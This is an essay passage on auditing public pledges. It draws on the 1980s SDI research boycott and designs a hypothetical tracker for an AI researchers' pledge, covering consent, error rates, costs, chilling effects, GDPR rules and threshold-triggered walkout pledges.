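A list of signers can also show who did not sign. Physics Today reported that 53 of the 73 members of the Illinois physics faculty had signed by the end of September 1985. Anyone in the department with access to the list could work out who the other 20 were. Those 20 may have supported SDI, disliked petitions or been on sabbatical, and none of them had agreed to appear on a list.

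Physics Today wrote of the petitioners' "evident desire" to bring moral pressure on scientists who were considering SDI work. Ruina, in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, shared the campaigners' concern about the programme's goals but objected to this pressure. He argued that academics rely on one another's judgement of their research, and that this judgement goes wrong once colleagues consider whether the cause behind the research is just. He had a point, since a young engineer with an SDI grant would have good reason to worry if her tenure committee was full of signers, even if all of them meant to be fair.

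Joseph Ballantyne, Cornell's vice-president for research, did not think that scientists who wanted to do SDI work faced any real threat. He said some opponents at Cornell had first wanted to ban it from the campus and then backed off. He believed they had realised that making research decisions depend on politics would set a dangerous precedent. Much the same objection applies to Hicks. He had a different kind of power from the signers, since he controlled other people's money and they withheld their own work, though a signer who sat on a hiring committee had some power over others too.

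In October 1985 the Tufts University faculty voted by a large majority for a non-binding resolution against Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) research on campus, but the administration declined to enforce it. A year later the faculty decided to publish a list of all research projects in the university's monthly journal, marking those with SDI money. By early 1988 the list had appeared in only one issue, and a physics professor was asking the administration to provide the information regularly.

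This was the part of the affair that most resembled a tracker, and an auditor could have used it to check the pledge at Tufts. But it exposed everyone who took the money, including people who had never promised to refuse it. A tracker of AI pledges could easily make the same mistake by publishing who works on a disputed project and leaving readers to guess who had broken a promise.

By 1988, Vera Kistiakowsky, a physicist who had circulated the pledge at MIT, saw little use in pushing it further. "You don't want to harass people who didn't sign the first time," she said.

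### Nobody checked whether the signers kept their word

To judge whether the boycott had worked, people looked at Congress and the Pentagon, as journalists later did with the AI pause letter. A spokesman for the SDI office said in October 1987 that the boycott had had "absolutely no impact". Opponents pointed out that congressional support for the programme had weakened, though one congressional aide admitted that he couldn't tell how much of this was due to the boycott. *Discursive Choices* examines how scientists moved between scientific and political arguments during the campaign. We found no published check of whether signers took SDI money.

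Such a check would have been feasible. A grant normally lists the researcher in charge, so an auditor with the names by department could have compared them with the SDI grants to those universities, allowing for applications submitted before signing. She would have caught professors who accepted money but missed those who applied and were turned down. She would also have missed most of the graduate students, who made up 43% of signers in May 1986, because students seldom apply for such grants. A student paid from her supervisor's SDI grant would have had to give up her stipend or arguably break her promise.

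Many other signers would have kept the pledge without trying. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*, the SDI office dismissed most of them as working in fields "not germane" to the programme. The office had an interest in playing down the boycott, but a theorist who studied distant galaxies had no opportunity to break the promise, like the Elsevier signers who had published nothing since signing. A useful audit would have counted only people who could realistically have received SDI money, and reported the others separately.

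A few people refused at some personal sacrifice. Ronald Probstein, a missile expert at MIT, turned down SDI funding, though reluctantly because other money was scarce. Barrett largely left optical computing, his field for 20 years, because military interest had made it too political for him, and concentrated on medical imaging. Science for the People chose these people because they had refused, so their cases don't show what the average signer did. It also does not report whether they had signed the pledge.

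### What AI company employees have to fear

Staff at AI companies are more like Hohenberg's laboratory colleagues than the professors, because their employer decides what they work on. A promise to avoid some kinds of work may therefore amount to a promise to leave the company.

Dismissal is the most obvious risk. Some signers of the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter feared retaliation, and in 2026 three former OpenAI safety employees described similar fear among their old colleagues. These accounts are first-hand, but they come from people with a grievance and do not establish that OpenAI dismissed anyone for signing a letter. DeWitt's case suggests why proof will be hard to get, since an employer can almost always find another reason.

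An employee who is dismissed may also lose shares. AI companies often pay staff partly in equity earned over several years, and anyone who leaves early normally forfeits whatever they haven't yet earned. An engineer a month away from receiving a large block of shares therefore has far more reason to keep her name off a list than one who received hers last week.

Foreign staff may depend on their jobs for the right to stay in the country. In the United States, a worker on an employer-sponsored visa who is dismissed usually has to find a new sponsor soon or leave, perhaps with a family. This risk can keep her from signing even if her employer never threatens her, and an organiser who studied only the signatures would miss her decision because her name would not be there. Comparing the share of foreign staff among named signers, anonymous signers and the whole company might reveal the effect,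 but asking for nationality would create another sensitive record.

The remaining risk is that a future employer or government will penalise someone for having signed. The nearest precedent is the mathematicians' 1968 advertisement, because the officials who read it also funded their research. Google and OpenAI employees who signed in February 2026 opposed the US defence department's wishes, and those who gave their names can't know whether an official will look them up if they later need a security clearance or a defence contract. This possibility isn't evidence that reprisals have happened. Companies can also seek names, as OpenAI reportedly did when it subpoenaed the founder of the Midas Project.

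In the 1980s, students at MIT wanted the university to guarantee that no student would lose funding for refusing to work on military research. A similar promise from an AI company to staff who decline a particular project might help here, and outsiders could at least check whether the company had published it. The promise wouldn't protect anyone from a dishonest manager, but a dismissed employee could cite it.

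### Have public signers accepted scrutiny?

People who sign publicly usually do so to gain influence, and it seems reasonable to say they have accepted some scrutiny in return. The SDI signers stated that they hoped to "persuade the public and Congress", and argued that researchers who took the money would lend their institution's prestige to the programme. Kogut, in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*, reinforced the case by mentioning that the signers included 21 Nobel laureates. Someone who lends her reputation to a cause by promising to refuse money can hardly complain if a reporter asks whether she has taken it.

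The argument is strongest for the laureates, because people were persuaded by their names. It is weaker for a graduate student, who added one to a total of 6,500 and whose name no member of Congress would have recognised. Similarly, it is stronger for a chief executive than for a junior engineer who signs the same AI letter. Organisers could account for this by publishing individual results only for signers whose names they had used in publicity, and a combined total for everyone else.

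The argument for checking a public promise also covers only that promise. The SDI signers gave up SDI money and agreed to let people check that they had, but they didn't agree to lose their funding from other programmes. Their critics stretched the argument much further. The Wall Street Journal supported Hicks in an editorial, writing that the rest of the country shouldn't have to "subsidize their virtue". But the signers' other grants paid for other research, and by Hicks's own account, the department awarded those grants to the best talent with the best ideas.

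A private tracker can put signers at risk even though it has no grants to withhold. The organisers of the 1968 advertisement had no contracts to withhold and were on the mathematicians' side, but once they printed the names, other people used them against the signers.

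## How a tracker for an AI researchers' pledge could work

Searches in October 2026 found no published proposal for checking what individual AI researchers do after they sign something. The closest is a May 2026 plan for a walkout that would begin only once enough researchers had promised to join. An organiser who wanted a tracker would have to build one from methods tried elsewhere, and an invented example can show how these methods might fit together.

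Suppose 1,000 named researchers promise that for two years they will not publish new methods for making AI systems better at AI research. This subject is close to the worry behind "Pacing the Frontier". All figures in this example are illustrative.

### Wording the promise and asking for consent

The promise might read:

> From 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2028 I will not be a named author of any public paper, preprint or code release that presents a new method for making AI systems better at AI research. Work that only measures what existing systems can do is exempt, and so is work I submitted before 1 January 2027.

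A stranger could check this pledge against published papers. But it restricts only publishing, so a signer could secretly do the same research for a company without breaking it. The organiser could prevent this by changing the wording to "I will not work on" such methods, but outsiders could then check only part of the pledge.

Most disputes would probably be about whether a paper measures AI research skill or improves it. A paper that introduces a test of this skill is exempt, but the same paper may also train a system to do better on the test. The signing page should explain how the pledge applies to a few cases like this, since signers of the 2018 weapons pledge had to look for its definitions in a press release.

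The form should ask each signer separately whether she makes the promise, whether the organiser may show her name, whether it may check her public work and write to her once a year, and whether it may publish the result beside her name. A signer who refused only the last would still count in the totals. The form should also state who will check and when results will appear, and warn her that strangers may keep copies of the list.

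### The registry and the yearly renewal

The registry would record each signer's name, ORCID number, affiliation, date of signing, answers to the four questions, and the version of the text they signed. The ORCID number would probably improve accuracy the most, because Leuven researchers following up on the Elsevier boycott could not identify 21% of their sample. The organiser would keep email addresses in a separate file and would need them for the full two years.

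The terms should also cover what happens if the organiser closes. OpenLetter.net's *Privacy Policy* allows the company to pass on signers' information in a merger, sale or bankruptcy. A researcher who trusts a campaign may not trust whoever buys its files, so it would be better for the registry to promise to delete them.

In January 2028, halfway through the pledge, the organiser would ask every signer to renew, amend or withdraw. To renew, a signer would confirm the promise and say whether she had published anything it covers. If she amended it, perhaps because a new job required an exception, the registry would show both versions with their dates, and the old wording would still apply to anything she did before the change.

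The organiser may also want to change the pledge's text for all signers. The protein designers agreed to revise their commitments "as needed", according to *Over 150 Scientists Commit to Ensure AI Safety in Synthetic Biology Research*. Unless the tracker keeps dated versions, nobody could later tell which text a signer had broken.

A signer could withdraw from the pledge on Monday and on Tuesday publish a paper that breaks it, after six months of work on the paper. The pledge could specify that withdrawal takes effect after 90 days, so that Tuesday's paper would still count as a breach. A signer who doesn't reply to the tracker should remain bound until the pledge's end date. Her entry would read "no reply in January 2028", and the tracker would keep checking her papers.

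### How many of the accused would be innocent

Each January a checker would look at the publications linked to a signer's ORCID number, search the main preprint and code sites for her name, and read the abstract of anything that might fall under the pledge. The checker would also use her own answer at renewal, mainly because an admitted breach needs no further proof. Outsiders could send tips, but a tip should count only if it points to a public document, so that a rival couldn't harm a signer with a rumour.

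The checker will still make mistakes. He may confuse two people with the same name, mistake a measurement paper for a forbidden one, or miss the fact that a paper was already under review in 2026. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 signers break the promise, and that the tracker catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the signers who kept it. It would flag 80 people who broke the promise and 45 who kept it, so 36% of the 125 people flagged would be innocent.

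In general,

innocent share = (1 − *b*) × *f* / [(1 − *b*) × *f* + *b* × *c*]

where *b* is the share of signers who break the promise, *c* is the share of breaches caught and *f* is the share of keepers wrongly flagged. The table keeps *c* at 80% and varies the other two.

| Signers who break the promise | Keepers wrongly flagged | Breakers flagged | Innocent people flagged | Innocent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
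| 2% | 5% | 16 | 49 | 75% |
| 10% | 5% | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 23% | 5% | 184 | 39 | 17% |
| 10% | 1% | 80 | 9 | 10% |

When more signers keep the pledge, a larger share of the tracker's accusations will be false, because there are more people to accuse wrongly and fewer violators to find. Organisers who expect nearly everyone to keep the pledge therefore have the most reason not to publish names.

The 23% in the third row is a measured figure, the lower limit for the Elsevier boycott from *On the Cost of Knowledge*. A two-year promise might be kept more often. Nobody seems to have measured the other two inputs for such a tracker. An organiser could estimate them by having two people investigate 100 signers thoroughly and comparing their verdicts with the results of the ordinary quick search.

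A right of reply would remove many of the errors. Before publishing anything, the organiser would send each of the 125 people the paper in question and the clause it seems to break, and give them 30 days to answer. If 36 of the 45 innocent people showed that an exception applied or that the paper wasn't theirs, 89 people would still be flagged, nine of them (10%) innocent. Some people who had broken the pledge would also contest the finding. If ten of them persuaded the checker, nine of the remaining 79 (11%) would be innocent.

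The nine who didn't reply would mostly be people who never saw the message, perhaps because they were ill or had changed jobs, so the tracker should not treat silence as an admission. Signers bound by confidentiality agreements should also be able to answer "I can't discuss this" without it counting against them.

### Names or totals

A tracker that published names without a right of reply would wrongly accuse 45 people. One that published only a total would announce that it had flagged 12.5% of signers, which is too high but accuses no one in particular. The 45 false flags and the 20 missed breaches also partly cancel out, and an organiser who knows the error rates can remove the rest:

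(12.5% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 10%

An organiser may know that about a third of the people on a list are innocent but not which ones, so they can't use that figure to correct individual entries.

A tracker could also check 300 signers chosen at random, which would estimate the share who broke the pledge to within about four percentage points. Publishing the names of those who broke it would be unfair, however, unless the tracker had checked every signer.

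Totals have drawbacks too. They put no pressure on any particular signer, and any deterrent effect of tracking probably depends partly on the risk of exposure. A breakdown by employer would also identify anyone who is the only signer at her company. The organiser could avoid this by publishing no figures for groups smaller than, say, ten.

The best compromise is probably to publish totals for all signers, and named results only for those who agreed to this on the form and confirmed that the paper is theirs. The named results would leave out signers who broke the pledge and refused permission, so they would look better than the totals. The organiser should publish the two together and explain the difference.

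### What a year of checking costs

| Task | Signers | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the public record | 1,000 | 20 | 333 |
| Have a second person check those flagged | 125 | 45 | 94 |
| Write to those flagged and read their replies | 125 | 30 | 63 |
| Chase people who ignore the renewal email | 300 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | | | 540 |

At 40 hours a week, this is 13 or 14 weeks of work a year for one person, which a small nonprofit could manage. Checking a sample of 300 would cut the search to 100 hours.

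The estimate depends mostly on the assumption that each search takes 20 minutes. If each took an hour, the total would be about 1,200 hours, or 30 weeks of full-time work. Heyman and colleagues called their hand search of the Elsevier signers time-consuming but did not say how many hours it took, so an organiser would do well to time the first 50 searches before promising a yearly report.

### Work that leaves no public trace

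If the organiser had chosen the broader wording, "I will not work on" such methods, the tracker would miss some breaches because the work was unpublished. A company may keep a new method secret for commercial reasons, and a government laboratory may classify it. A signer who worked on a secret method could break her contract or even the law by answering the renewal question honestly. Other work stays unpublished because nobody has written it up.

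As with the weapons pledge, a clean record is not evidence that a signer kept the promise if her employer publishes nothing, so the tracker should list her as unknown. If 400 of the 1,000 signers worked for such employers, the tracker could not show that more than 60% had kept the promise.

Secrecy also makes the accusations less reliable. Suppose that 60 of the 100 breakers did their work inside companies that published none of it. The tracker would catch 32 of the other 40, or 80%, and would still wrongly flag 45 keepers, so 58% of the people flagged would be innocent. Most of the breakers caught would work at universities, so readers might conclude that academics keep their word less often than company staff, when academics had only published more of their work.

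An organiser can do little about this, since employers have no reason to confirm what their staff work on. A confidential question at renewal that allows the answer "I can't say" would at least show how many signers are in this position.

### How many signers could tracking afford to lose?

To weigh the gain from tracking against its chilling effect, suppose that only 40% of signers would keep a harder promise if nobody checked, and that tracking raises the share to 60%. The 40% is close to Whitfield's estimate of the share of Giving What We Can members who were giving.

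Suppose 1,000 people would sign the pledge without a tracker and 400 of them would keep it. If a tracker raised the share who keep it from 40% to 60%, 600 would keep it as long as everyone still signed. If the tracker deterred 300 people from signing, 420 of the remaining 700 would keep the pledge, which is still a small gain. If it deterred 400, only 360 would. The break-even point is when a third of the signers are deterred (1 − 40/60). Beyond that, fewer people would keep the pledge than without a tracker.

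No study has measured either input for AI researchers. In the trial of weekly step goals, participants set goals in an eighth fewer weeks when the system posted both the goal and the result. If an eighth of the researchers who would otherwise pledge stayed away, tracking would only have to raise the share who keep the promise from 40% to about 46% to make up for them. But researchers have more at stake, so a much larger share could stay away.

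The calculation also assumes that the people deterred from signing would have kept the promise as often as everyone else. If most of them expected to break it, the tracker loses little by deterring them. If they are mainly people with insecure jobs or visas, who might have kept it just as faithfully, the tracker loses a lot, and the list comes to represent people who can sign with little risk.

An organiser could measure both effects by randomly splitting the people invited into two groups, offering one a pledge with results published by name and the other a pledge with only totals published. Both groups would know that someone would check their papers. The organiser could immediately compare how many people in each group signed, and after two years compare how many had kept the promise.

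### What European data protection law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would apply to a tracker run from the EU. It would probably also apply to an American tracker that followed researchers there, because it covers organisations elsewhere that monitor people's behaviour in the EU. If software scored the researchers, that would probably count as profiling, which under the GDPR includes automated judgements of a person's reliability.

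The regulation gives extra protection to data that reveal political opinions or philosophical beliefs. A signature on a pledge to hold back AI research may well reveal these, and a careful organiser would assume that it does. The organiser may still use such data if the signer has explicitly consented or has "manifestly made public" the data herself. A signature on a public list probably meets the second condition. Her private answers at renewal don't, and a checker's conclusion that she broke her word arguably doesn't either.

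Consent alone is a weak basis for a tracker because signers can withdraw it at any time. A signer who learned at the reply stage that the tracker had found a breach could withdraw consent and ask the organiser to delete her entry, so the published list would gradually lose the people who broke the pledge. "Legitimate interests" would be a better basis for checking public papers. It doesn't require consent, but the organiser has to weigh its own interests against the signer's rights. If she objects, the organiser must stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. It could argue that she made the promise publicly and wanted people to rely on it. The form would have to explain which checks depend on consent, since asking permission and then continuing after a refusal would mislead people.

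Organisers must also tell people what information they hold about them, normally within a month if they got it from another source. Two decisions by regulators show how this and the other rules apply to lists of named people.

In July 2021 the French regulator, CNIL, fined the chemicals company Monsanto €400,000 over a file on more than 200 people. According to Bloomberg's *Monsanto Fined For Illegally Keeping Tabs on Politicians, Media*, the company had ranked them by credibility and by influence on pesticide debates without telling them. International Business Times' *France Fines Monsanto For Illegally Running Watch Lists* reported that CNIL allowed such lists if they included only people who could "reasonably expect" to appear on them. Monsanto argued that the data were public and that it had never used the file, but BDK Advokati, a law firm, reads the decision as requiring notice even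 so. Signers of a tracked pledge could expect to appear in the tracker, but listing colleagues who never signed would be much harder to justify under that standard.

The second decision concerns research by EU DisinfoLab, a Belgian association that studies disinformation. The association analysed tweets about a scandal involving an aide to the French president. It used data on 55,000 Twitter accounts and sorted more than 3,300 of them into four political groups. After criticism, the association and a volunteer researcher posted the underlying spreadsheets online to show that the work was sound. The French regulator received 241 complaints, according to the Belgian Data Protection Authority's *Décision quant au fond 13/2022* (2022).

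The Belgian regulator at first proposed a warning and a reprimand, but its French counterpart insisted on fines. The association paid €2,700 and the researcher €1,200, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR penalties. The fines were small, but a volunteer who posts a tracker's spreadsheet could also be fined personally. The violations included a breach of the rule on political opinions, even though the tweets were public. Among other concerns, the regulator worried that publishing political profiles of identifiable people could expose them to discrimination, according to a summary reprinted by Conformally.

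The researchers who scored companies on the White House commitments rightly published the evidence behind every score, but a tracker of individuals that did the same could break the law. It could instead publish its questions and method, give each signer the evidence about her, and let an outside reviewer inspect the unpublished evidence in confidence.

The GDPR has exemptions for journalism and research, and each EU country must reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, including academic writing, in its own law. The Belgian regulator accepted that people who are not professional journalists could invoke the journalism exemption under the law that applied in 2018. They had to show that the exemption was necessary, based on factors such as the public interest of the subject, how well known the person written about was, and the consequences of publication. A later Belgian law limits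 the exemption to people who bind themselves to a code of journalistic ethics, so a tracker based there would need to adopt one to use the exemption.

The research exemption can excuse a project from notifying people individually if that would take disproportionate effort. That would hardly help the organiser of the invented pledge, who has every signer's email address. Wherever possible, researchers must also use data that don't identify people, and they still need a legal basis such as legitimate interests. The research exemption therefore suits a tracker that publishes totals, while one that publishes names would have to rely on the journalism exemption.

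The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, so an organiser should check which text is in force before opening the form. Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025) marks up the proposed changes.

### Deleting the records

Organisers may keep data that identify people only for as long as they need them, or longer for research with suitable safeguards. In the invented example, the last check would be in January 2029, and signers could reply until the end of February. The organiser would publish the final results in March and delete the individual records by 30 June. It would keep the totals, the method, and the number of people who had renewed, withdrawn or asked for early deletion, so that readers could still account for the starting figure of 1,000.

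Deleting the tracker's records could hurt a signer who was wrongly flagged and later cleared, because a copy of the accusation might survive on another site. The organiser should therefore send each signer their own record before deleting it.

### Pledges that take effect at a threshold

A researcher who fears being one of few signers might accept a promise that binds her only if enough others make it. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, published for comment in May 2026, proposes such a pledge. If at least *N* employees at each of the leading AI companies signed, every signer would stop working on AI capabilities for at least *K* months. The post leaves both numbers open and tentatively lists seven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The idea came partly from biologists who agreed to halt their work on mirror life, organisms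 built from mirror-image molecules.

The walkout pledge is conditional on the behaviour of other signers, whereas the "if-then" commitments that Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes are conditional on what a model can do. Under those commitments, a company must have certain precautions in place once a model reaches a dangerous capability.

Signers would give their real names and prove where they worked. The site would keep the names secret unless the threshold was reached. Until then, it would publish the number of signers at each company without naming the company. This would lower the risk of signing, but all the signers would be exposed on the same day. Staff in the United States on H-1B visas who lost their jobs over the walkout would have 60 days to find a new sponsor.

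The pledge's organisers would have to hold a secret list of employees, possibly for years. The organisers of the February 2026 letter avoided this by deleting anonymous signers' details within a day. The proposal has no real solution for verifying employment without alerting employers. It also recommends first running a confidential survey to learn whether researchers would accept any version of the pledge, and says the survey probably needs approval from a research ethics board.

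Requiring *N* people at *each* company lets the least willing workforce block the pledge. If *N* were 50, and 300 people signed at each of six companies but only 49 at the seventh, no one would walk out even though 1,849 researchers were ready to. Managers at the last company below the threshold could also exploit the rule by getting a few loyal employees to sign, which would bring the count to *N* and make the site publish everyone's names. A private confirmation round would help prevent this. The site would publish names only if enough signers at every company confirmed within two weeks.

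Nobody can break the pledge before the threshold is reached, so until then a tracker could only check the number of signers, and outsiders couldn't do that without seeing the list. After that, compliance would be hard to check, because a signer could comply by taking leave or by coming to work and refusing everything except safety projects, and neither would be visible from outside. A tracker could record public resignations and ask signers at the end of the *K* months what they had done, but their answers would again be self-reports.

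One commenter doubted that a walkout would slow AI much if progress depends more on computing power and data than on researchers. The author thought companies still needed their researchers but agreed that the researchers' chance to have a major effect might be running out.

A threshold would be easier to use in the invented pledge, because a breach would appear in print. The organiser could state on the form that the promise takes effect only if 1,000 people have signed by 31 December 2026, and that until then it will publish the number of signatories but not their names. If only 700 people had signed by that date, the organiser would delete the list and nobody would be bound.
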